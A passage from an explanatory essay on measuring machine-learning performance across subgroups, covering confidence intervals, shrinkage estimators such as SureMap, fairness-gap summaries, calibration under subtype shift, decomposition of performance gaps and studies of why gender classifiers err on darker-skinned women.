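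The transcribers had caused the gap. The rural students made more grammatical errors, such as misplaced articles and unfinished sentences, and the transcribers, who were urban, tidied these up despite instructions not to. The software wrote down what the students had said, and the audit counted each difference as a software error. Mishra and Gorana's team corrected the transcripts in two rounds, first undoing the grammatical repairs and then restoring filler words and half-spoken words. The word error rate for rural speakers fell and the gap disappeared.

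The study is small, but the same thing could easily happen between hospitals. Radiologists at different hospitals have different habits, and if a benchmark takes its labels from their reports, the labels in each hospital's row will reflect those habits. Adding test examples won't reduce this error. An evaluator can check for it by having one panel relabel a random sample from every row, including the rows where the model seems to do well.

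### How precise each row is

For a row with n independent examples and measured accuracy m, the usual 95% interval is

m ± 1.96·√(m(1 − m)/n).

At 90% accuracy, the margin of error is about ±6 points with 100 examples and ±3 points with 400, so halving the margin takes four times the data. The gap between two groups is measured less precisely than either group's accuracy, because both measurements contribute error. With 100 examples in each group, the margin on the gap is about ±8 points, so an observed gap of five points could easily be chance.

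The formula fails for very small groups and for perfect scores. IBM's classifier had a perfect score on about 27 lighter-skinned South African women in Buolamwini and Gebru's benchmark, for which the formula gives an error rate of 0% with a margin of error of zero. A better approach is to find the highest true error rate, e, at which a perfect score is still plausible. The chance of 27 right answers in a row is (1 − e)²⁷, which falls to 5% when e is 10.5%. So a perfect score there is compatible with a true error rate of about 10%, which is higher than the 7.1% IBM's classifier had for lighter-skinned women in the whole benchmark.

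The examples in a row are often not independent, so the real margin is wider than the formula gives. For example, 100 X-rays might come from 25 patients, with four each, and a model that fails on one image of a patient might tend to fail on the others. With a correlation of 0.5 between images of the same patient, the 100 X-rays hold about as much information as 40 independent ones, and the margin grows from ±6 points to ±9. The same applies to wildlife cameras that take bursts of nearly identical photographs.

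The lowest score in a table can also be low by chance, even if the table was fixed in advance. Suppose a model is exactly 90% accurate at each of 20 hospitals, and the evaluator tests it on 100 X-rays from each. On average, the lowest of the 20 scores will be about 84% and the highest about 95%. A report that gave only the range would show an eleven-point gap, even though the model is equally accurate at every hospital.

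### Borrowing strength from similar rows

Small groups are common once attributes are combined. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients. It has 2,689 women, 620 of them over 80, but only six of those 620 are Hispanic. Of the 32 combinations of gender, age and race, eight have fewer than ten patients. Evaluators usually drop such groups or merge them into a category like "other", which hides the people the evaluation was meant to find.

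Statisticians have a third option, which is to let a small row borrow information from the rest of the table. In its simplest form, the estimate for a row is a compromise between its own accuracy and the pooled accuracy:

estimate = w·(row's accuracy) + (1 − w)·(pooled accuracy), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²/n).

Here σ² is the variance of a single answer (0.09 at 90% accuracy), n is the number of examples in the row, and τ measures how much true accuracy varies between rows. Suppose pooled accuracy is 90%, τ is five points, and one hospital scores 60%. The estimate for that hospital is about 83% with ten X-rays, 68% with 100, and 61% with 1,000, because the other rows count for less as the hospital's own evidence grows.

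Mixed-effects regression applies the same idea while adjusting for other factors. The evaluator uses factors such as image quality and age, plus a separate adjustment for each hospital, to predict whether each answer is right, and assumes that the hospital adjustments follow a bell curve. This assumption pulls an extreme adjustment towards zero if few examples support it. Barocas and colleagues recommend these models for data with several examples per person and for intersectional groups, but warn that the models' assumptions may not hold.

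Herlihy and colleagues instead fit a regression to the row scores, with terms for single attributes and for their combinations. A penalty shrinks terms that the data do not support, so the estimate for a group of six can also use data from everyone of the same age or race. On two public datasets, their estimates were considerably more accurate than the raw row scores, especially for small groups.

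Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024), in *SureMap*, developed a closely related method. For a table of hospitals and scanners, it would work as follows:

1. Calculate the raw accuracy y and the number of examples n in every cell, such as scanner B at Hospital 1. Treat each raw accuracy as the true one plus bell-shaped noise with variance σ²/n.
2. Assume that a cell's true accuracy is the sum of four parts, namely a level shared by all cells, an effect of the hospital, an effect of the scanner and an effect of that particular combination. Each part has its own τ, which sets how large such effects tend to be.
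3. Choose the values of τ with Stein's unbiased risk estimate (SURE), explained below.
4. Given those values, calculate the most probable true accuracy for every cell at once. Statisticians call this the maximum a posteriori, or MAP, estimate.

In matrix form the last step is

estimate = (Λ⁻¹ + Σ⁻¹)⁻¹(Λ⁻¹θ + Σ⁻¹y),

where Σ holds the noise variances, Λ holds the variation expected from the four parts, and θ is a default guess, which Khodak and colleagues set to zero when there is only one dataset. It is the earlier compromise again, with a whole table in place of a single row.

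The third step is the clever one. Nobody knows the true accuracies, so nobody can see directly which τ gives the smallest error. Stein proved in 1981 that, if the noise is bell-shaped, the expected squared error can be estimated from the data alone. In SureMap the estimates equal y − Ay, where the matrix A depends on the τ values and sets how far each cell moves. The program minimises

‖Ay‖² − 2·trace(A),

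with each cell's movement weighted by n/σ². The first term penalises estimates that stray far from the raw scores, and the second rewards smoothing, because smoothing removes noise. No examples have to be held back for tuning, which matters when some cells have only six.

SureMap also has few settings. With 1,024 cells from five attributes, describing how every pair of cells varies together would take more than half a million numbers. SureMap needs only 32 values of τ, one for each subset of the attributes.

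Khodak and colleagues tested SureMap on hospital records, census data and speech recognition. They treated the average over all the available data in a cell as the true value, drew small samples, and measured how far each method's estimates were from that value. SureMap was clearly more accurate than the other methods on the hospital and census data, with the largest improvements in the small cells. On the speech data it roughly tied with an older shrinkage method. Most of the benefit came from the shared level and the single-attribute effects, and the effects of pairs of attributes added little. True values were available only for cells with at least 40 examples in the full data, so the trials don't directly show how accurate the method is for rarer groups.

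A second version pools information between organisations that use the same model. Khodak and colleagues trained an income classifier on Californian census data and evaluated it by race, sex and age in the other 49 states and Puerto Rico. With a tenth of the data, sharing roughly halved the typical state's estimation error relative to using its raw scores, and only two of the 50 did worse. In a speech test with 20 artificial clients, the error fell by a factor of 2 to 3.5 for every client. Hospitals that buy the same X-ray model could do this without exchanging patient records, because the method needs only each cell's average and count, plus an estimate of σ². Sharing helped even with two participants.

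A serious drawback of borrowing is that it pulls unusual rows towards the rest, so the smoothed table shows smaller gaps than the raw one. For the hospital with ten X-rays and 60% accuracy, the smoothed estimate of 83% would be badly wrong if the model really does fail there, even though such estimates are more accurate on average across many hospitals. Khodak and colleagues warn that smoothing can make a model look fairer than it is, and call it "extremely important" to look at confidence intervals too. Himmelreich and colleagues accept that Bayesian models may estimate fairness measures more accurately, but prefer confidence intervals because these allow a clearer ethical judgement about whether a group meets a standard. An evaluator can print the raw score, the count and the smoothed estimate side by side, so that a reader can see how far the other rows moved the estimate.

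### Judging many rows at once

A 95% interval misses the true value one time in twenty. With 20 independent rows, the chance that at least one interval misses is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest correction divides the permitted 5% chance of a miss by the number of rows. For 20 rows with 100 examples each, this widens the margin from ±6 points to ±9. When rows overlap, as "women" and "women over eighty" do, their errors tend to occur together, so the correction makes the intervals wider than necessary.

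Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use the bootstrap to account for the overlap between groups. They draw many new datasets of the same size from the original, with replacement, and for each one record the largest deviation from the original scores in any group. The level that this deviation stays below in 95% of the draws gives a margin that covers every group at once. They first rescale the deviations by group size, because otherwise the erratic scores of the smallest groups would make the margin too wide to be useful for any group.

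Cherian and Candès distinguish certifying that a model performs adequately for particular groups from flagging groups it may be harming. For certification, they require all the bounds to hold simultaneously with 95% confidence. They think a false alarm is less serious than a false certificate, so for flagging they limit only the expected share of flags that are false alarms. As an example, they audited COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, on 6,781 people in 58 groups defined by race, gender and age. They flagged groups whose false positive rate was at least five percentage points above average, keeping the expected share of false alarms to at most 10%.

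A hospital deciding whether to buy a model needs the first kind of statement, and a developer looking for faults to fix needs the second. Cherian and Candès also extend the method from groups to certain shifts in the data, which is close to what robustness researchers want.

### Which errors to count

Accuracy treats all errors alike. Suppose two hospitals each use the same model to test 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are sick. At the first, the model misses 50 of the sick and never flags a healthy patient. At the second, it finds all the sick but flags 50 healthy people. Accuracy is 95% at both. The false negative rate, the share of sick patients missed, is 50% at the first and zero at the second. The false positive rate, the share of healthy patients flagged, is zero at the first and 5.6% at the second.

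Barocas and colleagues point out that when a face-recognition system controls entry to a workplace, a false positive lets in a stranger and harms the employer, while a false negative shuts out an employee. Gaps between groups can also be far larger for one kind of error than for the other. NIST's 2019 study found that false positive rates often varied between groups by factors of ten to more than a hundred, much more than false negative rates did. A table of false negative rates alone would have missed these larger gaps.

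Separate rates need more data because each uses only part of a row. In a hospital where 1.2% of X-rays show pneumonia, 1,000 X-rays contain about 12 positive cases. If the model finds 80% of such cases, the margin on that figure is roughly ±23 points. A row with many X-rays can still have too few positive cases to estimate precisely how often the model misses disease.

Accuracy and error rate give the same information, since each is 100% minus the other, but readers respond to them differently. Barocas and colleagues quote a NIST report on the "high-nineties" effect, in which readers stop noticing differences between numbers close to 100. A fall in accuracy from 99% to 98% looks trivial, yet it doubles the errors. NIST therefore prefers to report error rates, which rise in proportion to the number of people harmed.

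### Confidence that stays high

Many systems give a confidence score with each answer, and users rely on it to decide which answers to check. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Calibration needs its own column in the table, because pooling the groups can hide miscalibration too. If a model has 80% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time at one hospital and 70% at another of the same size, it is calibrated overall but underconfident at the first hospital and overconfident at the second.

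Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, measured models' confidence on new varieties of a familiar category. A model might learn "vehicle" from cars and aeroplanes and then have to classify a ship. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, a standard network, on four image collections. Calibration error is the average distance between confidence and accuracy across 15 bands of confidence.

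| Images | Accuracy, familiar → new | Confidence, familiar → new | Calibration error, familiar → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 25 categories | 91.0% → 60.7% | 93.4% → 82.3% | 2.5 → 21.7 points |
| Living things | 89.2% → 56.8% | 93.4% → 84.4% | 4.5 → 27.6 points |
| Man-made objects | 84.0% → 45.3% | 88.1% → 71.8% | 4.4 → 26.5 points |
| Species photographs | 76.2% → 63.6% | 86.6% → 82.9% | 10.3 → 19.3 points |

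On the new subtypes, accuracy fell by 13 to 39 points, but confidence fell by only 4 to 16. To see whether confidence always falls so much less than accuracy, Su and colleagues corrupted familiar images with blur, noise and other distortions until accuracy fell by the same amount. Confidence then fell by 17.3 points on average, compared with 9.9 for the new subtypes, whose images were clear but unfamiliar to the network.

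In a hospital, unfamiliar cases are more dangerous than blurred ones, because a rule that sends low-confidence X-rays to a doctor would catch many blurred images but could miss a clear image of an unusual form of a disease. Su and colleagues also recalibrated the confidence scores on familiar subtypes, which narrowed the difference but did not close it. They trained these networks from scratch, and starting from a pretrained network reduced the overconfidence without removing it.

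### Gap, ratio and minimum

A table with dozens of rows and several measures is hard to compare with another one, so evaluators reduce it to a few figures. Besides the gap and worst-group accuracy, they use the ratio, which divides one row by another and also appears in some legal tests. These summaries can disagree about which system is better:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 95% | 84% |
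| Group 2 | 85% | 83% |
| Gap | 10 points | 1 point |
| Ratio of accuracies, worse to better | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Ratio of error rates, worse to better | 3.0 | 1.06 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 85% | 83% |

System B has by far the smaller gap and scores better on both ratios, but system A is more accurate for each group. Replacing A with B would narrow the gap by lowering accuracy for both groups, mostly for group 1. A also has the higher worst-group accuracy. Whether equality is ever worth such a loss is an ethical question, but readers won't notice it if a report gives only the gap.

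The ratio between two groups' results depends on whether it compares accuracies or error rates. System A's accuracies differ by about a tenth, but its error rate is three times as high for group 2. This discrepancy grows as errors become rarer. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* notes that false positive rates in face verification are often more than 100 times as high for the worst-served group as for the best-served, although the absolute differences in performance are often below one percentage point. If one group's rate is 3 in 100,000 and another's is 3 in 1,000, the gap is only about 0.3 percentage points, but over a million comparisons it means 3,000 false matches instead of 30. The ratio shows how unevenly the errors fall, and multiplying the gap by the number of uses gives the number of extra errors.

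A ratio also stops being useful when the smaller rate is zero. In *Gender Shades*, Microsoft's classifier made no errors on lighter-skinned men, so the ratio of its error rate for darker-skinned women to its error rate for lighter-skinned men is infinite. Morina and colleagues summarise a whole table by the logarithm of the largest ratio between any two cells. One remedy they describe is to add a few imaginary examples to every cell. With one imaginary error and nine imaginary right answers, a cell with no errors in 27 gets a rate of 1/37, or 2.7%. The choice of imaginary examples affects the result, most of all in the smallest cells. They also suggest bootstrap and Bayesian estimates, which show how uncertain the summary is.

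Worst-group accuracy has its own weaknesses. It doesn't reflect accuracy in any other group, and adding groups can lower it but never raise it, so a developer who tests 50 hospitals will tend to report a worse figure than one who tests five. It is also the figure most likely to be low by chance, as the example of the 20 equal hospitals showed. Developers should therefore report it with the number of groups, the size of the worst group and an interval, and ideally with a second measurement of that group on fresh data.

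### Fairness measures applied to news domains

The equality-difference measures use every row instead of just the extremes. For k groups or domains, the false positive equality difference is

FPED = |FPR − FPR₁| + |FPR − FPR₂| + … + |FPR − FPRₖ|,

where FPR is the false positive rate over the whole test set and FPRᵢ is the rate in row i. FNED is the same sum for false negatives. Zero means that every row has the same rates.

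*Where Detectors Fail*, published in July 2026, applies these fairness measures to fake-news detectors, using news domains in place of groups of people. The measures come from a 2018 paper by Dixon and colleagues on unintended bias in text classifiers. The table shows four of the eight detectors that the 2026 paper compares on Weibo21, a set of 9,074 Chinese social-media posts in nine domains. These include the paper's own method, EGMD. The last column is calculated by dividing the sum in the column before it by 18, the number of terms in the sum.

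| Detector | Average accuracy | Worst domain | FNED + FPED | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRML | 71.72% | 63.64% (education) | 0.563 | 3.1 points |
| MMDFND | 88.65% | 75.00% (science) | 1.586 | 8.8 points |
| DAMMFND | 91.58% | 86.96% (military) | 0.930 | 5.2 points |
| EGMD | 91.63% | 89.66% (disaster) | 0.542 | 3.0 points |

DAMMFND and EGMD have nearly equal averages, but DAMMFND's error rates vary much more between domains. MMDFND's average looks respectable, but the model gets a quarter of science posts wrong. On military posts, it is the best of the eight models, at 97.37%.

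MRML is a real example of the problem with system B. It has the second-best equality score of the eight detectors but is about 20 points less accurate than the leaders. A newsroom that chose by FNED and FPED alone would prefer it to DAMMFND, which is more accurate in all nine domains. The researchers sensibly rely on average accuracy, worst-domain accuracy and the equality differences together. They also report a single score that combines accuracy and equality, but treat it as supplementary.

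The difference between 86.96% and 89.66% is uncertain because the whole dataset contains only 339 military posts. Even if the researchers had used all of them for testing, the margin of error on DAMMFND's military score would be about ±3.6 points. They averaged five training runs and tested for significance across them, but this doesn't account for chance in which posts ended up in the test set. On FineFake, an English dataset, the same two detectors average 85.79% and 87.33%, and their scores on their worst domains differ by a more convincing 7.7 points.

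Sums of differences also grow with the number of rows, so a total for Weibo21's nine domains isn't comparable with one for FineFake's six. Chance inflates these sums too, because a row that is randomly too high and one that is randomly too low both add to the total instead of cancelling out.

To test whether unequal domain sizes cause the unequal results, the researchers built a balanced version of Weibo21. The original has 2,615 posts on society and 236 on science, while the new version has between 1,282 and 1,627 in every domain. EGMD's total fell from 0.542 to 0.338 and MMDFND's from 1.586 to 1.151, but DAMMFND's hardly changed. They conclude that imbalance is a major cause whose effect depends on the model. However, the drops may have other causes. Collecting new posts also changed the case mix, with the share of fake news among military posts falling from 65% to 24%. Larger domains also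 give steadier rates, which lowers a sum of absolute differences even if the detector is no fairer.

### Testing whether an average represents its parts

A different kind of summary leaves the average in place and adds a warning about how far to trust it. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose HARMONY, a number between 0 and 1 that is high when a benchmark's average is typical of its parts. Suppose part i has a share wᵢ of the questions and accuracy aᵢ, and the average is μ. The calculation has three steps:

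1. Give each part a closeness score Kᵢ = exp(−((aᵢ − μ)/b)²), which is 1 if its accuracy equals the average and falls quickly towards 0 as they move apart. The width b depends on how spread out the accuracies are, with a minimum of two points.
2. Multiply each closeness score by the part's share, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Call them pᵢ.
3. Calculate the entropy, −Σ pᵢ·log pᵢ, and divide it by log k, where k is the number of parts. The result is 1 if the pᵢ are all equal and 0 if a single part has all the weight.

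Benchmarks often come without labelled groups, so Uzunoğlu and colleagues form them from questions for which a model produces similar predictions. If the groups are already known, as with hospitals, an evaluator needs only their sizes and scores.

They calculated HARMONY for 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 language models. They then removed near-duplicate questions from over-represented parts and measured accuracy again. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, stayed fairly stable. Scores on PubMedQA, which covers medical research, shifted substantially, so a model's published PubMedQA result depends heavily on the benchmark's mix of questions. Part of this difference arose because the procedure removed more questions from benchmarks with low HARMONY.

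HARMONY is harder to interpret than a gap or a minimum. Suppose three hospitals supply 60%, 30% and 10% of a test set, and the model's accuracies on them are 94%, 92% and 61%. HARMONY is then 0.59. If the model were equally accurate at all three, HARMONY would rise only to 0.82, because unequal group sizes also lower it. If accuracy at the third hospital were 80%, HARMONY would be 0.62, barely higher than before, because the closeness score is practically zero in both cases. Uzunoğlu and colleagues intend HARMONY to measure how performance is spread, not how large the differences are. It can alert a reader that an average is unrepresentative, but the reader still needs each hospital's accuracy to find out that the model is wrong for about four in ten patients at one of them.

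## Working out what a performance gap means

A table of scores can show that a model does worse at one hospital than at another, but not whether the model is at fault, because some hospitals have harder cases.

### Three hospitals and one model

Suppose a chest X-ray model is 98% accurate on easy cases and 80% accurate on hard ones at hospitals A and B. Easy cases make up 90% of the total at A but only half at B. Hospital C has the same mix as B, but the model is only 60% accurate on hard cases there.

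| | Share of easy cases | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, hard | Overall accuracy | Overall, if half the cases were easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 90% | 98% | 80% | 96.2% | 89.0% |
| Hospital B | 50% | 98% | 80% | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| Hospital C | 50% | 98% | 60% | 79.0% | 79.0% |

The 7.2-point gap between A and B comes entirely from the case mix and disappears when the mix is the same. C is still 10 points below B with the same mix, so something about the model, the images or the labels must be different at C.

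Equal scores also don't prove that a model works equally well at two hospitals. Suppose 75% of hospital D's cases are easy and the model is 62% accurate on the hard ones. The model scores 89.0% at D, the same as at B, although it is 18 points less accurate on D's hard cases than on B's.

The size of the remaining gap also depends on which mix the evaluator uses. With A's mix, B would score 96.2% and C would score 94.2%, so the same failure on hard cases would lower C's score by only two points. An adjusted score therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports the mix.

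### Four ways in which groups differ

Real cases are rarely labelled "easy" or "hard". Pfohl and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) instead classify the differences between groups by how the model's inputs relate to the correct answers.

| Kind of shift | What differs between groups | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs | The risk for given inputs | One group is older, but people with the same medical record have the same risk in both groups |
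| Outcome shift | The risk for given inputs | The inputs | People with the same record return to hospital more often in one group, because fewer of them can afford their medicine |
| Label shift | How common the disease is | How the disease looks | Pneumonia is more common in one group but looks the same on an X-ray |
| Presentation shift | How the disease looks | How common the disease is | A rash looks red on light skin and purplish on dark skin |

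Covariate and outcome shift apply when the inputs help cause the outcome, as age and medical history do. Label and presentation shift apply when the outcome causes the inputs, as pneumonia causes a shadow on an X-ray. Several shifts can occur together. Pfohl and colleagues treat group membership as a stand-in for unrecorded influences that vary between groups, such as living conditions, rather than as a cause in itself.

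None of these shifts guarantees equal scores, even for the best possible predictor. Such a predictor uses each person's true risk given the inputs, but outcomes are harder to predict when that risk is closer to 50%. Suppose that in one group, half the patients have a 5% risk of disease and half have a 95% risk. A model that uses these risks to predict the more likely outcome will be right 95% of the time. In a second group, where half have a 30% risk and half have a 70% risk, the same model will be right only 70% of the time. No model with the same inputs could do better for either group.

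The 25-point gap may still require action. If the second group's records are less informative because its members get fewer medical tests, they would benefit from more testing rather than a better algorithm.

### Comparing a group with a matched population

To separate such differences from other causes, Pfohl and colleagues compare each group with a version of the whole population that resembles it. The comparison works as follows:

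1. Choose a variable V that might explain the gap, such as the difficulty of the case.
2. For each person i in the test set, estimate wᵢ, the probability that someone with that value of V belongs to the group.
3. Calculate the model's average score over the whole test set, using these probabilities as weights.
4. Subtract this average from the group's own score.

If mᵢ is the model's score on person i, the result is

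T = (group's average score) − Σwᵢmᵢ / Σwᵢ.

When T is close to zero, V explains the gap. The weights can't exceed 1, so a few unusual people can't dominate the average, as they can when an evaluator reweights the group to match the population.

Suppose hospitals A, B and C each supply 1,000 X-rays, and V is difficulty. C supplies 500 of the 1,900 easy cases and 500 of the 1,100 hard ones, so matching C's mix gives each easy case a weight of 500/1,900, or 0.26, and each hard case a weight of 500/1,100, or 0.45. The model's accuracy on the reweighted population, which is half easy like C, is 84.5%, so T for C is −5.5 points. This is smaller than C's 10-point shortfall against B because the population includes C's own errors. For the same reason, T for B is +4.5 points, although the model does no better at B than at A.

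The right choice of V depends on how the groups differ and on whether the model's inputs include group membership:

| Difference between groups | V that explains the gap, if the model does not use group membership | V that explains the gap, for the best possible model that does |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Inputs | Inputs or predicted risk |
| Label shift | Correct answer | Predicted risk |
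| Outcome shift, presentation shift or a mixture | None of these | Predicted risk |

Under covariate shift, two people with the same inputs have the same risk and get the same prediction, so matching on inputs removes the gap. Under label shift, sick people have the same distribution of inputs in both groups, as do healthy people, so the model catches the same share of sick people in each group. The gap disappears when the evaluator compares the groups separately among sick people and among healthy people. Matching on predicted risk tests whether people with the same prediction have the same actual risk in every group.

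Pfohl and colleagues checked these results on simulated data, using 50,000 training and 20,000 test examples in each setting. The simulations generally agreed with the theory. Matching on inputs removed the gaps under covariate shift, but in the other settings it did so only when the inputs almost completely separated the groups. Giving the model each person's group generally improved its predictions in those other settings.

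They then used census records from California, covering people in six racial and ethnic categories, to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year and whether someone on a low income had public health insurance. Inputs such as age, education and occupation explained more of the gaps for income than for insurance. For insurance, adding race and ethnicity to the inputs improved predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that the other inputs missed something relevant.

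### When the comparison misleads

A matched comparison can hide a fault in the model. Suppose a model does badly on patients over 80 because its training data contained few of them, and most patients at one hospital are over 80. Matching on age would attribute the hospital's low score to its patients' ages, although more training data might fix the problem. Pfohl and colleagues warn that their method cannot distinguish such a poor fit from a difference that would remain with the best possible model. Matching on predicted risk has a similar weakness, because even in a badly fitted model, a given predicted risk can correspond to the same outcome rate in every group.

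The correction can also succeed trivially if the inputs reveal which group someone belongs to. The weights are then close to 1 for that group and close to 0 for everyone else, so the evaluator compares the group with itself. This is a particular risk when the groups are hospitals, because their scanners can leave recognisable traces in the images. Matching on a few chosen variables, such as age and severity, is safer than matching on everything in the X-ray.

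Selection bias, which arises when some people are more likely than others to enter the data, can invalidate both the raw and the matched comparison. In one of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations, the dataset includes 80% of people without the outcome in each group, but only 50% of people with the outcome in the first group and 25% in the second. Among people whose true risk is 50%, the outcome would therefore appear in 38% of the first group's records and 24% of the second's. A model that fits these records perfectly would underestimate risk in both groups, and more so in the second. A test on data collected in the same way would not reveal these errors.

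The damage from selection bias depends on what determines who enters the dataset. If selection depends only on the inputs or group membership, the best model that uses both will still predict correctly in the full population. If selection depends only on the outcome, that model's predicted risks will be wrong, but a given prediction will still correspond to the same risk in every group. This is no longer guaranteed if selection depends on the outcome together with the inputs or the group. The evaluator can't tell which of these happened from the test data alone, so they have to find out how people entered the dataset.

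### Splitting a loss of accuracy into three parts

Pfohl and colleagues built on a method from the study of distribution shift, meaning changes between the data a model learns from and the data it meets in use. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare a training source and a new source on the kinds of case that both contain. If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of a case x in the two sources, they give it a weight proportional to

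p(x)·q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

This is large only for cases that are common in both. They then divide the loss of accuracy into three parts:

1. The loss at the training source when its mix of cases changes to the shared mix. This reflects familiar cases that are harder.
2. The loss from moving to the new source while keeping the shared mix. This reflects a change in how inputs relate to outcomes.
3. The loss at the new source when the shared mix changes to its own mix. This reflects cases that were rare or absent in training.

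If hospital A is the training source and C the new one, the shared mix has 79% easy cases. Accuracy falls from 96.2% to 94.3%, then to 90.2% and finally to 79.0%, so the three losses are 1.9, 4.1 and 11.2 points. Only the second loss compares the two hospitals on the same mix, but some of the accuracy lost to the failure on C's hard cases is counted in the third, because C has so many of them. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the division between the first and third losses is somewhat arbitrary.

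With many inputs, there are too many kinds of case to list, so Cai and colleagues train a second model to estimate the probability that each case came from each source. They use these probabilities to calculate the weights.

In one test, researchers trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether people had jobs. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland. Of the three parts of the loss, the second accounted for 6.3 points and the others for 0.8 and 1.4. The researchers knew the cause because they had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and differs between the states. Adding it raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

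In another test, they trained the model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to the general population. The third part accounted for 17.2 points, nearly all of the loss, and training on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data instead included people of all ages but too many young people, the three parts of the loss were 2.0, 0.3 and 5.2 points. The third part was again the largest, which suggested collecting new data, yet reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. The decomposition can narrow the choice of remedies, but the evaluator still has to try them.

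It can also show why a remedy failed. Cai and colleagues studied a method that trains a network to represent old and new satellite images in similar ways. Compared with ordinary training, the method reduced the first and third losses from a total of 7.4 points to 1.7, but raised the second from about zero to 5.3. The network's representations of the old and new images became more alike, but the same features no longer indicated the same land use.

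This decomposition compares two sources at a time and requires some overlap between them. It works for averages such as accuracy, but not for worst-group accuracy. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) goes further by attributing losses to particular variables, with confidence intervals and without a detailed causal model. For images and text, an evaluator would first have to reduce the data to a few features.

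### What caused the errors in gender classification

The South African check in *Gender Shades* did not establish whether skin colour itself caused the errors on darker-skinned women. In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of skin type directly by editing the photographs. Most of them worked at IBM, one of the companies audited in *Gender Shades*.

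The researchers assembled a close copy of the parliamentary benchmark, with 1,204 portraits, and ran it through IBM's classifier as it stood in August 2018. The classifier was 82.5% accurate for darker-skinned women and at least 98.5% accurate for each of the other three groups. They then lightened or darkened the skin in the portraits without changing other features. One method shifted the brightness by a fixed amount. A slower but more realistic method adjusted the whole range of brightness values to match a different skin type.

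On the classifier's scale from 0 (female) to 1 (male), lightening the skin changed the score by no more than 0.1 for 87% of darker-skinned women with the first method and 77% with the second. Muthukumar and colleagues concluded that skin type by itself had a minimal effect.

The effect may not have been zero, though. With the more realistic method, nine of the 212 darker-skinned women got the right label only after lightening. That is about 4 percentage points, compared with a gap of 16 points between darker-skinned and lighter-skinned women.

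Muthukumar and colleagues also noticed that most of the misclassified darker-skinned women had short hair:

| | Share with short hair | Accuracy, short hair | Accuracy, long hair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 72% | 75% | 92% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 46% | 90% | 99.5% |

Hair length plays the same role here as the mix of easy and hard cases did at the hospitals. These figures imply a gap of about 15 points between the two groups of women. If darker-skinned women had short hair as often as lighter-skinned women, the gap would be about 11 points. This estimate is rough because the table implies an accuracy for each group about three points lower than the paper reports.

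To remove hair altogether, the researchers trained other classifiers on images cropped to the face. One was 66% accurate for darker-skinned women and 81% for lighter-skinned women, so they concluded that hair was not the driver either. This result shows that a gap can arise without hair, but it doesn't rule out hair as a partial cause of the original errors, because the new classifiers may have relied on different features.

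Finally, they used a simple network of their own to search for the smallest part of each image that was enough for the label "female". Lips, eyes and cheeks stood out, often with make-up. They suggested that networks trained mainly on photographs of celebrities might have learned features that are less typical of women of African descent.

Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, used artificial faces, which let them vary hair as well. All four researchers had ties to Amazon Web Services, whose parent company also sold face-analysis software. They generated 1,000 sets of eight faces that varied in skin tone, hair length and gender but were otherwise as similar as possible. Human annotators rated every face so that the analysis could account for unintended differences. On two classifiers the researchers had trained themselves,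 skin tone again had a negligible effect, while hair length, age, make-up and facial hair mattered. The classifiers made more errors on women with short hair.

The generator sometimes changed more than one feature at a time. It often gave men beards when it lengthened their hair, and tended to add earrings when it made a dark-skinned face look female. Balakrishnan and colleagues point out that a classifier could use the earrings as a clue, which might hide a real weakness on darker-skinned women. If their result holds, developers should collect more photographs of short-haired women and long-haired men of every race, as well as more photographs of darker-skinned women.

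Balanced training data did not close the gap in Krishnan, Almadan and Rattani (2020), *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups*. They trained five networks on a dataset with seven racial categories, most of them similar in size, and all five networks were least accurate for Black women. Four of the five were 80–84% accurate for Black women and 90–94% accurate for white women.

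Accuracy for Black women fell further when Krishnan and colleagues trained on a dataset with more men than women, even though Black women made up 11% of it, compared with 7% of the balanced dataset. The imbalance may not be the only reason, because the dataset with more men was also only about an eighth of the size. The researchers suspect that facial shape contributes to the lower accuracy, because Black men's and women's facial measurements tended to fall in the same cluster, but they don't rule out an effect from the way skin reflects light.

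*Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) suggests that the gap is avoidable. It tested three gender classifiers on two sets of artificial faces. Two classifiers did worst on Black women, with accuracies between 32.5% and 58.5%, while the third was at least 95.5% accurate for women in every racial category. If one classifier can label these faces correctly, the faces are not inherently ambiguous, and the other two classifiers are at fault.

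Error rates can also vary with appearance within groups. Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2025), in *When Algorithms Play Favorites*, used 13,200 artificial faces and found more errors on those meant to look less attractive, especially among non-white women.

Newer benchmarks record more of the features that might explain a gap. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) presents 10,318 images of 1,981 consenting people, with details of their hair, the lighting and the camera. Some models were less accurate for people who use the pronouns "she/her". Engadget's *Sony has a new benchmark for ethical AI* reports evidence that their more varied hairstyles were a factor.

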